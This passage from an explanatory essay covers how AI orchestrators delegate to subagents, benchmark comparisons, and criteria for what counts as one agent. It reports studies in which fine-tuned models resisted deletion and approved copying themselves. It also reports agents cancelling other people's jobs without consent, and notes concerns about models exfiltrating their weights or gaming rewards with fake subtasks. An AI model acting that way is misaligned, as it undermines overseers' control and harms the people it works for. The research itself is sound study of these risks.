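| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GAIA | 60.6 | 54.6 (OpenHands) | not run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Terminal-Bench | 35.7 | 24.3 (Mini-SWE) | 34.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SWE-bench | 70.0 | 68.0 (OpenHands) | 25.0 |

AOrchestra scored highest in eight of the nine rows, with a wide lead when using Gemini-3-Flash and often a narrow one with other models. The exception was DeepSeek on SWE-bench, where a single minimal agent resolved eight more issues per hundred.

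These results compare whole systems, and Claude Code is the only one with pre-written subagents. Ruan and colleagues left it out on GAIA because it is a coding agent unsuited to those questions. Half of its remaining runs used Gemini-3-Flash, a model from another company. Its SWE-bench scores were also suspiciously low: it solved 22% and 25% of the issues, while the simple ReAct loop solved 64% and 63% with the same two models. Fixed subagent roles can hardly explain a gap that large, because Claude Code can also work without subagents. On Terminal-Bench with Claude Haiku 4.5, the fairest of these comparisons, AOrchestra solved one more task out of 70 than Claude Code.

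AOrchestra differs from the other systems in several ways besides writing roles at run time. It starts each attempt in a fresh context, has a model summarise each subagent's work, and passes on a selection of the history, which may help by itself. A proper test would keep all of this and replace only the roles with a fixed set written in advance.

AOrchestra also depends on more pre-written text than its description suggests. Ruan and colleagues wrote a separate main prompt and subagent prompt for each benchmark. The main prompt for Terminal-Bench includes a warning that each new subagent starts in a fresh container, so earlier work is lost. The main prompt for SWE-bench lists things to verify, such as whether the subagent ran the tests. Every SWE-bench subagent starts with the pre-written persona "You are an autonomous software engineering agent tasked with solving GitHub issues", followed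 by pre-written rules.

The main agent fills in the task, the context and the model in these templates. Only the GAIA template also lets it choose tools, from a list of five. So on two of the three benchmarks, AOrchestra's subagents had a fixed role and a task set at run time, much like Anthropic's code reviewer.

### A second test of AOrchestra

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) reran AOrchestra in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* to compare it with their own system, POrchestra. They added GAIA2, a set of 128 scenarios with simulated email, calendar and shopping programs, where new messages can change the task halfway through. They also included AutoAgents, in which a model designs a team for each task before the work begins; in this test, the roles and workflow then stayed fixed. The table shows results with Gemini-3-Flash, in per cent.

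| System | GAIA | GAIA2 | SWE-bench |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| ReAct, single agent | 69.1 | 46.9 | 53.0 |
| Mini-SWE, single agent | 75.2 | 29.7 | 75.0 |
| AutoAgents | 57.6 | 18.8 | 67.0 |
| AOrchestra | 76.4 | 39.8 | 76.0 |
| POrchestra | 78.2 | 53.9 | 77.0 |

AOrchestra's lead over Mini-SWE on GAIA shrank from 22 points in the first paper to two questions out of 165. AOrchestra scored slightly lower than before, but the gap shrank mainly because Mini-SWE rose from 58.2% to 75.2% with the same model on the same questions. A competitor's score evidently depends heavily on who sets it up. On GAIA2, AOrchestra did worse than the single ReAct agent.

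The best evidence here against settling roles beforehand is that AutoAgents scored zero on GAIA2's adaptability scenarios with all three models that Feng, Li and colleagues tried. But in AutoAgents a model wrote the roles, not a person, and the whole workflow was fixed along with them. A Claude Code main agent with pre-written subagents can still change its plan each time a subagent reports back. The result is therefore stronger evidence against fixing the plan in advance than against fixing the roles.

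### A subagent that can ask for a different job

In AOrchestra, the main agent can correct a bad delegation only after the subagent has finished or run out of steps. In POrchestra, a subagent can pause at any point and request a change to its task, context, tools or budget. The request includes the subagent's progress and evidence that the change is needed. The main agent then either stops the subagent or revises the assignment, in which case the same subagent continues with its history intact.

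For example, one question required finding the estimate of Greenland's 2020 population that Wikipedia gave on 1 January 2021. The subagent had tools for searching and reading web pages, but found only newer figures in more than twenty attempts. It then asked for access to old versions of the page. The main agent added a tool for running code and explained how to query Wikipedia's revision history. The next step returned 56,081, which rounds to the correct answer of 56,000.

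Feng, Li and colleagues also switched off each kind of change separately on GAIA2. Success fell by 10.2 percentage points without changes to the task, 7.8 without changes to the context, 7.1 without changes to the tools and 6.3 without changes to the budget. The freedom to question the task therefore mattered most, although with 128 scenarios the differences between these drops could be due to chance. POrchestra also cost about 40% less per GAIA2 task than AOrchestra with DeepSeek-V3.2 subagents, because the subagents wasted fewer steps.

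*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy by how little the user is involved, so a subagent that keeps coming back with requests is less autonomous than one that struggles on alone. But the subagent that makes requests has more say in its own task. A designer who wants "more autonomy" therefore needs to decide whether that means less user involvement or more say for the subagent. On GAIA2's changing tasks, more say for the subagent seems to be more useful.

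### Models trained to create subagents

The main agent can also learn to delegate through training. When Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to copy a stronger main agent's decisions, its GAIA score rose by 11.5 points. But it also made 56% more attempts in total, and the cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Part of the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than better-written roles.

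The Chinese company Moonshot AI went further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of having it copy examples. Its *Kimi K2.5* announces a model that can direct up to 100 subagents "without predefined roles or hand-crafted workflows". A later version, K2.6, can direct up to 300, according to the company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*.

Moonshot trains only the main agent and leaves the subagents unchanged. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* compares this to training the coach and not the players. The reward depends on the quality of the final result, how much work actually ran in parallel, and the share of subtasks completed. It has to prevent the main agent from giving everything to one subagent or creating pointless subtasks that only give the appearance of work. In practice, "without predefined roles" means that the main agent assigns each subagent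 a specific role, instead of a person writing the roles in advance.

Running more subagents doesn't guarantee a faster result. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer. How well the main agent arranged the subtasks mattered more than how many ran at once.

*E³-Orch* (2026) likewise trains only the main agent. In *General learned delegation by clones* (2026), by contrast, a model learns to start copies of itself in separate contexts. The copies share its parameters, so training can improve how they carry out subtasks as well as how the original model assigns them. The copies still start work only when the original model assigns them a subtask.

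Feng, Li and colleagues used the subagents' requests to train the main agent. When a request revealed a poor assignment, a model wrote a short correction for the main agent to learn from. In one case, the main agent had guessed a website's address and sent a subagent to an essay-writing service. The correction was to avoid giving unverified addresses. Copied examples alone raised the small model Qwen3.5-9B's score as a main agent on GAIA2 from 29.7% to 43.8%, and adding this training raised it to 49.2%.

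Few of these methods address the last choice in the table, when to stop. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 works up to May 2026 and found no method that explicitly trained this choice. Zhang also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models to coordinate subagents, so we can't tell how much of Codex's or Claude Code's delegation comes from training and how much from prompts.

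### Why teams still write roles in advance

A pre-written role is a file, so a team can treat it like code. Colleagues can read the reviewer's checklist before anyone uses it, and version control shows who changed it and when. If the reviewer starts missing exposed passwords, the team can compare the old and new prompts on the same set of planted bugs. A role that the main agent writes at run time exists only in the record of that run. When it fails, the team has to work out whether the main agent wrote a bad prompt or the subagent followed a good one badly, and the next run may use a different prompt.

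Anthropic gives similar reasons in its advice on working with agents. Its teams keep role instructions in skill files so that others in the company can quickly set up the same type of agent. They also record which kinds of task each agent has handled reliably, and give it more freedom on those tasks after repeated successes. One group of agents eventually handled 500 bug fixes independently. Defining the role first made greater autonomy possible later, because people knew what they were trusting the agent to do. Again, Anthropic doesn't compare these teams with teams that worked differently.

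Roles written in advance also make an agent's limits easier to test. Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, prompts, tools and environment, and changing any of them could require a new test. A main agent that writes a new role prompt for every subtask is constantly changing the prompts. The certifier would have to test how the main agent delegates across many tasks, which is harder than testing a dozen fixed roles.

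Weaker models may also need more guidance. GLM-5 did worse with free roles, and in the PRIME experiments, leaving worked examples out of the prompt hurt a small model far more than a large one. But Anthropic warns that guardrails written for an older model may keep a smarter one from finding more creative solutions, and recommends retesting tasks after each change of model.

The two approaches are easy to combine. In the login review, the file could specify what the reviewer must never skip and what it may not change, while the delegation message covers the details of the page. Based on the POrchestra results, the most useful addition to the file might be an instruction to return early, with evidence, if the task looks wrong or a needed tool is missing. The main agent could then correct the assignment and resume the same reviewer.

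## Whether a subagent is a different agent

The harness can resume a reviewer using only its agent ID. What we count as one agent determines whether the resumed reviewer is still the same agent, and whether it was ever a different agent from the one that started it. This question rarely comes up with people because a person's body, memory and character normally stay together, while in AI systems they are often separate.

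In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Each tree is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the grove is also one organism. Kulveit lists several things that could likewise count as one AI, including a conversation, a trained model, a family of models, a character that a model plays, and all of today's AIs as a loose collective.

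### Five criteria

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If agents with the same weights are the same agent, then Claude Code's main agent and all the subagents on its model are one agent. On this view, as *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) defines it, anything that runs those exact weights is the same individual, wherever it runs, and changing the weights produces a different individual. Kulveit thinks this is the most common view in AI safety, where people ask, for example, whether a model could copy itself out of a company's data centre.

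A second criterion is the running conversation. The philosopher Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads", not to models or hardware. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises the argument, which works by elimination:

1. It can't be the weights, because they are only numbers and do nothing until a machine runs them.
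2. It can't be a particular machine, because one machine serves many chats and the provider can move a chat to another machine without the user noticing.
3. It can't be one model running across a changing set of machines, because a user can switch models partway through and still seem to be talking to the same partner.
4. That leaves the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far as its context. Chalmers calls each step the successor of the one before and compares this relation to memory.

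Congdon mostly accepts this but doubts that threads hold together as well as Chalmers suggests. In principle, two models could take turns writing single tokens and still produce a coherent answer. A user can also tell a chat partner to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread then continues, but hardly anything is left of the character the user was talking to.

That character is what matters if we count by persona. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chat system as playing a role that its prompt sketches and the conversation keeps refining. In one example, the model plays twenty questions and has to think of an object. At the end it names one that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it can't have chosen one at the start. Shanahan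 and colleagues think roles work the same way. A prompt such as "You are a senior code reviewer" allows a range of possible reviewers, and each answer narrows the range. They also argue that the model has no true voice of its own beneath the roles.

Unlike models before fine-tuning, today's products have a character trained into them. But Kulveit argues that the weights behind Claude could also support a sneaky character called Fraud, and that with enough data developers could probably train a different model to play Claude. Counting agents by persona can therefore split one model into two agents or combine two models into one agent.

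We can also count agents by function, the job each one has in a system. A team that lists a release manager in its roster counts this way, and may keep the entry when it changes the agent's prompt or model. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, also uses labels based on function. An operator is someone who builds a product on Claude, and a user is someone who interacts with that product. The labels depend on role in the conversation, so a person, a company or another AI can be either one.

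The last criterion is whom the agent acts for. "Claude's Constitution" uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. When one instance of Claude directs others, it acts as their operator, user or both, and it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. A subagent therefore has no authority over the main agent just because they have the same weights. If Claude is negotiating for one person and another instance is negotiating for someone else, Claude should be courteous to the other instance but doesn't have to follow its instructions.

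### Five cases

An ordinary fresh subagent that runs on the main agent's model is the same agent as the main agent if agents are identified by their weights. It has a different conversation, role prompt, function and immediate principal. The table applies the criteria to five less ordinary cases.

| Case | Weights | Conversation | Persona | Function | Principal |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A fork just after it splits, compared with the main agent | same | shared past, then separate | same | different | different |
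| One prompt run twice | same | different | same prompt | same | same |
| A resumed subagent, compared with its first run | normally same | same | same | same | same, unless the user resumes it |
| A new agent under an old name | same if the definition is unchanged | different | same if the definition is unchanged | usually same | usually same |
| A named agent whose model someone replaces during a conversation | different | same | same prompt | same | same |

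The fork is the hardest case for Chalmers. The fork and the main agent's next turn both receive the whole earlier conversation, so both are successors of the same step. But if each were identical to the earlier agent, they would be identical to each other, even though they have different tasks and neither has access to the other's work. Philosophers call this the problem of fission. The simplest answer is to count them as two threads with a shared past.

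When a prompt runs twice, neither run receives the other's conversation, so there are two threads, but they match on every other criterion. Even with the same persona and identical starting text, the two runs may settle on somewhat different reviewers, as in the game of twenty questions. One might be strict about naming and the other about error messages.

The criteria agree most about the resumed subagent. The exception is a stricter version of the conversation criterion, also from Hao and Ho, that identifies the agent with one running process. Under this version, another process that continues from the same context is a different individual. This seems too strict to be useful, since a user's chat partner would be replaced whenever the provider moved the chat to another machine. The subagent's principal can also change. If the programmer restarts the subagent by typing into its transcript,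 its new instructions come from the user instead of the main agent.

A new reviewer under the name `auth-review` takes over the old one's function but none of its conversation. It may start with notes from earlier reviewers, but these don't make it a successor in Chalmers's sense, because a successor has to receive the conversation itself. However, some harnesses replace the older part of a long conversation with a summary, and a good summary could contain nearly the same text as a good set of notes. The definition that Congdon quotes doesn't specify how much of the conversation has to survive for the thread to continue.

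If someone replaces an agent's model during a conversation, the agent is new only by the weights criterion. If they instead edit the agent's definition and the next review starts fresh on the new model, the conversation is new as well. The persona may also change more than one would expect from the prompt, since Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 behaved very differently when given the same librarian biography.

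### Asking the model

We can't settle these cases by asking the model, because its answer depends on how developers trained it. Kulveit claims in *The Artificial Self* that a model's picture of itself affects its behaviour, and Hao and Ho tested this on five open-weight models. They fine-tuned separate copies of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, which contained no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

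They then told each model about another deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked the model whether it considered that deployment to be itself. Such a deployment is close to a fork just after it splits. They also proposed to shut the model down and give its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated one. The table shows the average results for the five models.

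| What the model learned to identify with | Said the identical deployment was itself | Accepted replacement by an identical deployment | Accepted replacement by an unrelated deployment |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| No extra training | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its model family | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Its preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% |
| Its running process | 0% | 11% | 5% |

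In an earlier test, models that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject deleting every copy of those weights. They mostly accepted being shut down if they knew the same weights would keep running elsewhere. Models that identified with anything other than the running process approved copying themselves in 42 to 53% of answers, compared with 15% without the training, even though the copy had no practical use.

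Hao and Ho trained each variant only once and tested it with multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. The answers still show that a model's claim that a fork is "me" mainly reflects its training. The claim isn't evidence about what the fork knows or may do. Hao and Ho didn't test whether a model that regards a copy as itself reviews the copy's work more leniently.

### Which criterion to use

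We need an agent's weights and the text it reads to predict what it will do. Congdon similarly identifies the thing we talk to with the weights, the context and the method for choosing each token. So if a team changes an agent's model or prompt, the agent's record of reliable bug fixes becomes weaker evidence of how it will perform, even if its name and job stay the same.

When assigning blame for a subagent's mistake, it is useful to look at its conversation and its chain of principals. The transcript records what the subagent read and did, and the chain of principals leads to the people who can answer for it. If a reviewer subagent approved code with an exposed password, its transcript might show that the main agent told it to ignore the configuration files, and the main agent's transcript might show that the user had asked for this. The weights can't distinguish between agents on the same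 model, but they are the most likely cause if the same mistake keeps appearing in unrelated conversations.

Whether to grant an agent access depends mostly on whom it acts for, and then on its function. Two people's assistants may have the same weights and persona, but neither should be able to read the other person's email. For secrets, it also matters what the agent has already seen in the conversation. A fork has received everything in the main agent's context, so removing its tools can't keep that information from it.

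Running the same model again in a separate conversation provides less independent evidence than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer finds half of all bugs. If it has an even chance of catching each bug on every run, a second run raises the expected total to 75%. If it always finds the same half, a second run finds nothing new. In both cases the runs use the same weights in separate conversations, and we can't tell from a single run which case applies. Since copies of one model share many of their errors, the second case is a real possibility.

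Different inputs can make copies behave less alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents on the same model each chose which service to use, and at most eight of their requests could succeed. In some groups, all nine agents received the same random number, while in others each agent received its own. Both conditions used the same prompts overall, grouped differently. With two models, Sol and Gemini, the agents chose each service about equally often in both conditions, but groups wasted less capacity when each agent had its own number. Separate numbers help when agents need to spread out, but this result doesn't show that a random number would help a reviewer notice a bug that its model always misses.

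Training can also link agents that share neither weights nor a conversation. *Different senses in which two AIs can be "the same"* gives the example of Claude and GPT taking turns while developers reward them as a single player. If developers trained a writer and a reviewer this way, and raised the reward whenever the reviewer approved the code, the reviewer's approval would be weak evidence that the code was good, even though the two ran on different models.

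### One agent for everyone, or one for each person

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whom an agent acts for. The study used 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent received everyone's requests in one context. In another, each person had a separate agent with its own context, and the agents could message each other. The third arrangement was the same as the second, except that the agents could not send messages.

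In the token-budget scenarios, for example, 4 to 16 researchers wanted to run jobs overnight on a shared allowance. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the allowance was 100 million. Each researcher told only their own agent why their jobs were important. In the release-queue scenarios, four people each wanted a fix merged before a deadline, and in the clinic scenarios, urgent patients needed appointments in a full calendar.

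For the first two resources, the table shows the value the agents achieved as a share of the best possible plan's value. For the clinic, it shows how often they both booked the urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient they had moved.

| Shared resource | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per person, with messages |
| :- | :- | -: | -: |
| Token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
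| Token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Release queue | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| Clinic calendar | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the remaining scenarios, which involved shared food orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

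Unlike the coordinator, each agent in the team served a different person, had its own context, and started with only that person's request. Paliskara and colleagues didn't test a team whose agents had separate contexts but all worked for the same person, as Claude Code's subagents do. Their results therefore don't measure what an ordinary subagent loses by having its own context.

Some of their follow-up tests suggest that separate contexts weren't the main problem. In the token-budget scenarios, they added a lead that served no researcher and directed the other agents. When they also told the lead to rank the jobs by value, the Claude teams beat the coordinator when there were four or eight researchers, but not sixteen. In the release queue, teams with a lead and a shared order of priorities reached 97%, and Opus 5 agents did about as well with the priorities alone. In the clinic, stricter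 instructions on booking urgent patients raised the teams' scores to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's. The agents still had separate contexts in all these tests. The original teams often lacked an agreed way to decide between people's requests, or an agent that took on that job.

Separate contexts did matter in the food orders and bookings. When an agent completed an order, someone had already sent it the special request in 94 to 99% of cases, but the request was in its context in only 47 to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases, preventing agents from checking out until they had read their messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of these cases, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without this restriction.

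Kulveit raises the possibility that AIs with similar training could coordinate without communicating, because each can predict what the others will do. The token-budget scenarios showed little sign of this. Without messages, teams of Opus 5 agents achieved only 7% of the possible value, and teams of Sonnet 5 agents achieved 2%. Even with messages, a smaller share of agents took part as the teams grew. In teams of four, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents did something during the night, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did.

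Counting agents by weights is particularly unhelpful here because it would treat a team of sixteen as a single agent, even though its members can interfere with each other's work. On the GPT and Qwen models, agents cancelled or shrank each other's jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did this 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had higher group scores than runs of the same scenario without it, so what was good for the group could be bad for the researcher who lost a job.
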